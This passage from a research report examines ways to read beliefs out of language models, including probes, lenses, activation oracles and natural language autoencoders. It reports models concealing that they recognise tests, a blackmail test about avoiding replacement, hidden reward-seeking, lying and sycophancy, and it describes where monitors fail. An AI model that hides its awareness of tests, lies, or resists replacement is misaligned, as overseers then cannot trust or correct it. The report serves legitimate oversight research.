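A complete log is impossible if models have the endless "p or q" beliefs, and each of Chalmers's shortcuts has a drawback. Logging only active beliefs would make the list finite, but it would omit the gender model's secret during any refusal that does not draw on it. Logging only the most significant beliefs requires ranking them, and a tester may not know in advance which ones will matter. Searching for beliefs that meet a criterion, such as being about the user, is closest to what testers can do now, but they cannot draw conclusions from it about beliefs that do not meet the criterion.

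### Writing the list from outside

The simplest way to write many candidates is to fill in a template with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a model works as an office assistant and reads ten people's email, and a tester wants to know what it has concluded about them. The tester chooses 20 relations, such as "manages", "distrusts" and "is lying to". Ten people form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so the template yields 90 × 20 = 1,800 propositions, or 3,600 with their negations. Wording each one in four ways produces 14,400 sentences that express the same 3,600 propositions.

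The number of propositions grows much faster when they can contain other propositions. To cover what the model thinks each person believes, as in "Carla believes that Ahmed distrusts Ben", the tester must pair each of ten names with each of 3,600 propositions, which adds another 36,000.

Negations help separate disbelief from having no view. If a test marks neither "Ahmed distrusts Ben" nor its negation as believed, the model may have no opinion. If it marks both, either the test is faulty or the model is inconsistent. Paraphrases show whether the result depends on the wording. The list also needs rivals such as "Ahmed distrusts Carla", because under Fierro and colleagues' weaker definition, believing something means being confident of it compared with the alternatives. The rivals have to be plausible, since almost any candidate would look believed next to an absurd one such as "Ahmed distrusts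 the Moon".

The list should also include propositions that the model never volunteers, or it will mostly contain beliefs that the model expresses anyway. A tester can look for them in subjects the model avoids, or ask what would have to be true for one of the model's odd choices to make sense. Another model can write some of the candidates. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate about ten thousand false facts in 31 subject areas, each with a matching true one. They wanted facts to implant, but the same procedure could supply candidates and rivals. Adding candidates takes little effort, but each one is another chance for a false alarm, a problem covered in a later section.

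A template contains only the kinds of proposition its author thought of. The office list has no entry for "These emails are fake", which may be the belief that matters most.

### Putting propositions together from parts

The usual way to test for a proposition in a model's activations is to train a probe for it. With 20 names and 190 countries, that would take 3,800 probes, one for each proposition of the form "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers describes a method that needs far fewer, called propositional probes, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024. One probe picks out names in the text the model has read, and another picks out countries. A third, the binding probe, determines which name goes with which country. The method then outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

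The binding step combines the detected concepts into propositions. Without it, detectors for the four concepts would give the same result whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Peru or the other way round. The method relies on an earlier finding that when a model links two things, their activations share values in a "binding subspace", a small set of the directions along which activations can vary. By comparing those values, the probe can match Greg with Italy.

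Chalmers calls the method suggestive but far from open-ended. Someone still has to choose the relation and the categories, so the list of propositions is a template that the probes fill in. Training the probes also requires texts for which the researchers know the right answers. Such texts are easy to get in a small invented world and much harder to get from ordinary conversations.

### Readers that produce words

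Activation readers turn a model's activations into words without starting from a candidate proposition, so they can produce candidates that no tester had considered.

The logit lens is the oldest and simplest method described here, and it needs no training. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its final activations by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer, ranking the tokens as if the computation had ended there. This works reasonably well in late layers, but the ranking is often meaningless in earlier layers because they encode information differently.

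The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ alters the final activations, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

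J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the activations would make the model more likely to say across many contexts, including words it is not about to say in this one.

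In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens's readout just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the substituted item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The lens therefore finds something that influences what the model reports, at least for single words.

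The lens also misses a lot. The part of the activations it can describe accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation, and each entry in its basic output is a single token. In another experiment, the model read a passage set in the past. When it had to predict the next word, its prediction fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when the model had to say when the events took place. The model used the information in both cases, so a tester who searched the readout for "past" would have missed it in the first.

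A word that does appear in a readout may not be part of anything the model believes. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" was the top word in the readout across a range of layers. The word came from the instruction and is not evidence of a belief about oranges. Even telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction. A tester who sees "fake" in a readout still has to find out what is supposed to be fake, and whether the model believes it is fake, suspects it, or is reading about someone else who does.

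Sparse autoencoders replace the model's vocabulary with a much larger set of learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts activations into a code and then rebuilds them from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. It also penalises the network when too many units of the code are active at once, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, so each activation becomes a combination of a few features. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time.

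The features come without names, so a person or a model labels each one by examining the texts and pictures that activate it most. Claude did the interpreting, and just under half of the 34 million features seemed interpretable. Labelling can add content that the activations do not contain. For example, the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" also responds to other bridges, so its label is too specific. The set of features also has gaps, since only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have features of their own.

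Most feature labels name concepts. Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to propositions, such as one said to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. If a log shows active features for "Australia" and "hot", a tester can't tell from it whether the model believes that Australia is hot, believes that it is not, or is only considering the question. The tester can turn the two words into candidate propositions and test those.

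### Readers that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to examine and trained a small set of extra weights on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about the instructions a model had been given, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the original texts.

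To question the oracle, a tester writes a prompt with placeholder tokens and adds the activations to the oracle's own at those positions. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the one under examination, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The second term has the direction of v and the length of h, so unusually large or small activations do not disrupt the oracle. The oracle then answers in ordinary language. An open question, such as "What is the model hiding?", can produce a new candidate, while a question such as "Does the model believe that the user is a woman?" requires a candidate to start with.

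Karvonen and colleagues tried this on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On other models, which follow hidden instructions that arrive in an encoded form, the oracle was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52. On the gender model, results depended heavily on how the oracle was trained. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions reached 91 per cent with the best learning rate but only 65 per cent with the next best.

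An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the model's prompt and answering from it. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a sentence containing a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to state a detail about the person, such as Maria's favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. These answers must have drawn on more than the prompt. But the openly available models answered over 80 per cent of such open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so asking a model is far more accurate when it is not concealing anything.

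The oracle also answers when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and they report that it often guesses wrongly. Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that four oracles were correct on 17 to 65 per cent of samples, and compared ways of estimating confidence in each answer. One method that takes little computation is to rescale the probability the oracle gives its answer word, using examples with known answers. For hidden beliefs, such examples exist mainly where somebody has planted the belief in the model.

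### Readers that write descriptions

Natural language autoencoders are designed to work without known answers. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two adapted copies of the model under examination. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description several short paragraphs long. The second, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Anthropic, where the researchers work, counts a description as good if the reconstruction is accurate.

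Starting from unaltered copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Then they trained the two together. At each step the verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer match. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

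FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In this formula, ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The system scored between 0.3 and 0.4 with the summaries alone, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the full training.

A description can score well without being true. It may not even mean what it appears to mean, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

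False statements are a more serious problem. The verbalizer wrongly described a text on Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such errors remained about equally frequent throughout training. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. Claims about the model's beliefs can't be checked against a text, and these patterns may not hold for them.

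*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the explanations can pick out the true account of an activation from false ones. They did so in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with fluent accounts in which one, two or four claims had been made false. Guessing would score 50 per cent. According to the paper, this happens because training rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from others, and a partly false description can do that very well. This is a problem for testing beliefs, because "The model thinks this is a test" and "The model thinks this is not a test" differ in a single claim.

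Some experiments give better evidence for a whole proposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. Both versions contain the concept of an even number, so the result suggests that the descriptions had captured what the model took to be true of even numbers.

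The tool has also helped with harder searches. According to the blog mpt.solutions, an automated auditor looked for the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits in a specially trained Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool's descriptions and in less than 3 per cent without them. This is useful for drawing up a list, since one correct suggestion among several wrong ones may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims and combined information from several layers and tokens. They also found that early training makes the descriptions better at all the auditing tasks, but very long training can make them worse at some.

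### Does the model think it is being tested?

The most closely studied candidate is "I am being tested". A model that believes this may behave better than it would in ordinary use, making safety test results too favourable. Developers usually look for the belief by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, give the rate of such remarks.

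A model that mentions being tested less often may be recognising fewer tests or commenting on fewer of those it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. When asked after the interaction, it identified tests in 45.5 per cent of cases, up from 12.5 per cent. These later answers do not establish what the model believed during the interaction, because the question itself may have changed that belief.

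Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the activations of Opus 4.6 for the belief that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation, generated a description of the activations at each token, and had a grader decide whether the description referred to a test. They counted a conversation as showing the belief if at least one description did. On 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97 per cent of the time. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model did not mention any suspicion in its reasoning, but one description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

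Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16 per cent of tests of destructive behaviour during coding, although it did not mention a test in any of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent, according to mpt.solutions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4 per cent) as showing such signs.

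The comparison is necessary because one positive among 50 descriptions is enough to mark a conversation, so even a small error rate can produce many false positives. If each description had a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly marked, and the errors were independent, 39 per cent of conversations would be marked by mistake. Only 4 per cent of ordinary conversations were marked, which indicates that the real error rate is much lower, at least for conversations of that kind. The two marked conversations from ordinary use were both about designing evaluations, so the concept of a test could have been active without the model believing that it was being tested.

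The researchers also varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test, by making test scenarios more realistic and, separately, by altering activations connected with the belief. The measured rate moved in the expected direction each time, even among conversations where the model said almost nothing about tests. This is evidence that the descriptions track something related to the belief. It is weaker evidence that any single verdict is right, since a measure can move correctly on average and still often be wrong about individual conversations.

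The Jacobian lens gives some independent evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its readouts during some safety tests. When they removed the corresponding components from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it otherwise concealed. So these components affected its behaviour, as a belief that it was being tested would.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to measure how often such readers are right about individual prompts. This required a model that shows, without saying so in words, whether it has recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about tests and the symbol from its reasoning. The researchers then used the symbol as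 a label for each prompt. They had built the readers on the original model, and the readers had no information about what the symbol meant.

The label works roughly as it should. When the instructions identified the model as a member of the invented family, it added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, and telling it that it was not being tested lowered both figures to 0.1 per cent or less. Without such hints, the model's use of the symbol depended on obvious signs of an exam question and hardly at all on suspicious intentions behind a request, so the label covers only part of what people mean by test awareness.

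The researchers scored each reader by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt with the symbol than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. They used four sets of prompts and took the median AUC. The best of ten probes reached 0.661, the best of 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens reached 0.717, and the best way of using an activation oracle reached 0.632. These are the best results from many attempts, so they probably overstate how well the methods work. On one of the four sets, all three were close to guessing. Without its special training, the oracle's underlying model reached 0.580.

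One high score, on a set of reasoning problems called BBH, turned out to be an artefact. Every prompt in the set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A reader could therefore do very well without detecting any belief.

The study used only one model and did not include natural language autoencoders. The readers may also have done poorly because the model had not yet recognised the test at the token where they took its activations. Even so, a tester could not safely conclude from one of these scores whether the model believed a given prompt was a test.

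The experiment also shows why the wording of the list matters. Telling the model that it was deployed (in real use) left the rate on MMLU at 98.3 per cent, whereas telling it that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be undergoing an evaluation, yet several of their readers worked by contrasting "evaluation" with "deployment". A list with only those two options would treat compatible propositions as mutually exclusive. A better list would include "This question comes from an exam", "Someone is grading this reply" and "The people in this scenario do not exist", each with its own negation, because a model can believe any one of them without the others.

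## Scoring candidates with a probe

Once testers have a list of candidate propositions, they need a way to score each one that does not depend on what the model says about it. They usually use a probe, which takes the activations a model computes while reading a statement and returns a number between 0 and 1. Testers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, then apply it to the candidates and interpret a high score as a sign that the model treats the statement as true. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on what the probe learned from its training statements.

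### Training the probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a standard procedure, taken from an earlier experiment by Azaria and Mitchell. The tester collects short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). The tester then runs the model on each statement and records its activations at one layer and one token. The token is usually at or near the end of the sentence, because activations at the first word cannot reflect the words that follow. Finally, the tester trains a classifier to predict from the activations alone whether a statement is true.

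To find out whether the probe has learned anything general, the tester leaves one subject out of the training data and then tests the probe on it. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, using the model LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the omitted subject ranged from 69 to 88 per cent.

The simplest common probe uses logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

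p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

A mass-mean probe skips the adjusting. Its weights are the difference between two averages:

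θ = (average h of true statements) − (average h of false statements)

p = σ(θ · (h − μ))

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 2), then θ = (2, −1) and, if there are equally many of each, μ = (2, 1.5). A candidate with activations (2.5, 1) differs from μ by (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of this difference with θ is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82.

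To score a candidate such as "Ahmed distrusts Ben", the tester inserts the sentence at the relevant point in the conversation, records the activations and applies the probe. It helps to score the negation too, because a model may accept whatever it has just read, and then both sentences will score high. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) average p⁺, the sentence's score, with 1 − p⁻, where p⁻ is the negation's score. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the combined score is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75.

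Probes differ more in their training statements than in their mathematics. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes. All are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the activations, as in the formulas above. Their training sets range from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", to 129,776 responses.

### Pairs in place of labels

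In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. The tester doesn't have to know which of the two is true, only that one of them is. Training looks for a probe that makes the following quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the scores of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, a probe could satisfy the first term perfectly by scoring every sentence 0.5.

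For scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total loss of 0.10. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.25. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of only 0.01, but so do scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so the method can sort sentences into two groups but can't identify which group is true. The confidence term also pushes scores towards 0 and 1 regardless of how confident the model is, so Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe could at best reveal yes-or-no beliefs, not credences.

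In the original study, accuracy was often above 80 per cent and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers, but it was only 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, where 50 is the lowest possible result. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula because it divides the pairs consistently and confidently. Burns and colleagues had included a step meant to prevent this, but it failed here.

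More careful preparation might remove that shortcut, but Farquhar and colleagues gave a more general reason for doubt in 2023. According to Schouten and colleagues' summary, they proved that for any probe the method finds, there is an arbitrary other probe that scores equally well on the method's formula. They also showed in experiments that such methods miss the truth when another feature of the text stands out more.

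### What the labels leave open

Labels don't solve the problem either, because they record whether statements are true, and the tester wants to know what the model treats as true. On ordinary training statements, what is true matches what the model treats as true, and several other properties match both. The last row of this table describes the gender model from earlier in the report when it is talking to a man.

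| Statement | True | Widely believed | The assistant would say it | The model believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no | no | no |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis | no | yes | no | no |
| The user is a woman | no | no | no | yes |

A probe that tracked any of the four properties would get the first two rows right. Adding common misconceptions to the training set, as in the third row, would rule out a probe that tracks popular opinion. Only the last row separates the model's belief from the other three properties, and a tester can include such rows only if they already know what the model secretly believes.

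Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might track, including "true and easy to verify online", "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" and "accepted by scientists". Better training statements can exclude some of these but not all, because a tester can only label claims that are already settled. That rules out training on claims such as "France is hexagonal" and "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Mistaken labels make the problem worse. One standard dataset labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, so a probe that tracked what textbooks say would score better on that sentence than one that tracked the truth.

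Even a probe that gets every fact right might not be measuring the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he thinks, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. A probe is similarly trained to turn the model's activations into correct answers, whether or not the model uses those activations the same way.

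A recent experiment shows how badly this can mislead a tester. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a simple game. The instructions state a secret value, 0 or 1. If the user claims to be an ally, the model should report the value, and if the user claims to be a rival, it should report the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the true value from conversations with allies, where the model is honest, and then applied it to conversations with rivals. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival, the probe's AUC averaged 0.006, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. A tester might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But in conversations with allies the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training could not determine which of them the probe would follow. With rivals they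 are always opposite, which means that

AUC as a probe for the truth + AUC as a probe for the required answer = 1

and the same probe scored 0.994 at predicting the required answer. Another probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true value perfectly.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for part of the improvement. Since the instructions stated the value outright, the probe may have found just a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu claims only that the information was present, not that the model believed it or used it. To tell the two properties apart, Jayabahu needed labelled examples of the model lying, and testers have no such examples for a belief they haven't discovered.

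### A reporter that gives the human answer

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the worst case in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. A second program, the reporter, takes the system's internal state as input and answers questions about the vault. People train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could pass this training by translating what the system has worked out, or by working out what a person watching the cameras would think. The two kinds of reporter give identical answers as long as people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the first kind answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is still there. A truth probe trained on human labels is a very simple reporter,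 and it could be of either kind.

One could reply that further consistency tests would expose the reporter that imitates people, since people's opinions often clash. Suppose 60 out of 100 people believe A, 60 believe B and only 20 believe both. A probe for "most people believe this" would mark A and B each as believed, but not "A and B". Training on pairs would not reveal this fault, but a test that included conjunctions would.

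The problem with this reply is that a person can be consistent and wrong. Someone fooled by the camera into thinking the diamond is still in the vault will also believe that nobody has taken it, that the vault is not empty, and whatever else follows. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability rules out some alternatives to truth but leaves many others. Using the consistency tests in training may not help either, because training could then produce a reporter that imitates an unusually consistent person. To distinguish that reporter from an honest one, a tester needs cases where the model knows something that human observers would get wrong and the tester has learned the answer some other way. Researchers have tried to create such cases by implanting beliefs in models, as a later section describes.

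### Negation, wording and difficulty

In practice, probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for LLaMA 30B classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

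Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they consistently scored false sentences above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. In the early layers, whether a sentence is true seems to be mixed up with whether it contains "not", and a tester who used only positive sentences would have missed this. Layer choice does not explain the earlier failure in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, though, because they used layers close to the end of their model. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, so they may have been more prone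 to picking up accidental features.

A probe might also succeed because of patterns in the wording of the test sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by training classifiers on the words alone, with no access to a model. For probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, the result depends on the test. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes for two models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both judged Spanish–English translations with 97 per cent accuracy. The word-only classifier scored 49 per cent, so the probes had clearly found something in the activations. In another test, the training sentences all said that one number was larger than another, and the test sentences said "smaller". The word-only classifier scored 0 per cent, presumably because reversing the comparison reverses the answer for any two numbers. The probes also failed to transfer, scoring 7 per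 cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one.

Rewording a statement may also make a probe less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes tests in which researchers changed the form of statements but not their meaning, making them less and less like text the model had seen in training. Poulis and colleagues, who cite the work, say it found truth probes more fragile than people had assumed.

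Probes also do worse when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on the same task with two cities reached only 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A low score for "Exactly two people in the office distrust Ben" may therefore reflect the probe's limits more than the model's beliefs.

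The instructions around a statement can also change which probe weights work best. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best weights for simple facts were almost unrelated to the best weights without the question. The question sometimes helped, as when it raised the AUC on simple facts from 0.96 to 1 for probes trained on one-step arithmetic. A tester should train the probe on statements in the same format as the candidates, or at least check that it works in that format. All these results come from four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

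### New kinds of truth and new kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, which is good evidence that the probes were not tied to a single subject.

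Nearly all of the same probes failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on two sets of lies. For the first set, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science exam questions, then asked again with a message from a user who gave a different answer and claimed, for instance, to have a PhD in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie told to please. For the second set, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected falsehoods. A probe that tracked factual truth should have scored near 0 on this second set, because the labels were reversed, and one that tracked what the user expected should have scored near 1, but the probes did neither.

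The failure on answers given to please would be alarming if the model withheld what it believed. But the model may have changed its mind, because a mathematician's opinion is also evidence. In that case, its second answer was not a lie, and a good belief probe should not mark it as one. The experiment does not show which happened.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. They conclude that models contain some truth directions that apply to many kinds of statement and others that apply to only one, and that training a probe on a single kind may not find the broadest. Further training as a chatbot appears to make a probe trained on one kind work less well on another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths were tested on answers given to please, and their AUC fell from 0.74 before the chatbot training to 0.62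 after it.

They can also explain almost all the variation in how well a probe transfers, using a measure of how similar two probes are:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The weights of the two probes are a and b, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the measure, because they cannot change the probes' scores much. This measure accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary measure of the angle between two directions. It requires a probe already trained on the new kind of statement, so it can explain why a probe failed on a certain kind of lie, but it cannot predict whether one will work on beliefs that nobody has labelled.

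### The text around the candidate

A tester often wants to score a candidate in the middle of a conversation, where the surrounding text can affect the score. Some of this influence is appropriate. For example, if an email reveals that Ahmed has reported Ben to the police, "Ahmed distrusts Ben" should score higher. Schouten and colleagues measured how much of the influence is appropriate.

They gave models school science questions with a proposed answer, for example that New York has its shortest period of daylight in December. Before the answer they placed premises that bear on it, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere". They compared this with three other versions, one with no premises, one with unrelated premises and one in which random characters replaced the premises. To express the size of an improper effect, they divided it by the size of the proper one:

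relative effect = |p(answer after irrelevant text) − p(answer alone)| / |p(answer after premises) − p(answer alone)|

For Llama 2 7B, a logistic probe trained without premises gave an average score of 0.50 to answers presented alone, 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers that they contradicted. This shows that the model used the premises. But the relative effect was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so irrelevant text moved the scores about as much as relevant text did. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. A tester who scores "Ahmed distrusts Ben" before and after the model reads an email should repeat the test with an email about the office car park. If the two changes are of similar size, the first change is not evidence that the model has learned anything about Ahmed.

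The score is also harder to interpret when the text itself makes a claim, because a model might take each assertion in its context as true or might go by its own view of whether the assertion is true. If an email says that Ahmed distrusts Ben, a high score may mean that the model believes it, or only that the model is processing text in which somebody has said so. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo 7B and found signs that further training to follow instructions had made it more inclined to treat assertions as true in its later layers.

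### Models that play a role

Chatbots can take on a character and assert what the character would believe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to look for signs that the model comes to believe these things too. They chose ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of some period as characters. For each character, they prepared 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that 0 was its average for ordinary false statements and 1 was its average for true ones.

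Describing the character in the prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as that character every time the researchers asked. Training it on 300 answers in character also worked well, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. More thorough training, on a written description of the character's outlook and the model's own reflections in character, raised the scores of the false beliefs by 0.12. Models trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, sometimes become hostile or immoral in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In a model with this fault, the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, the largest change.

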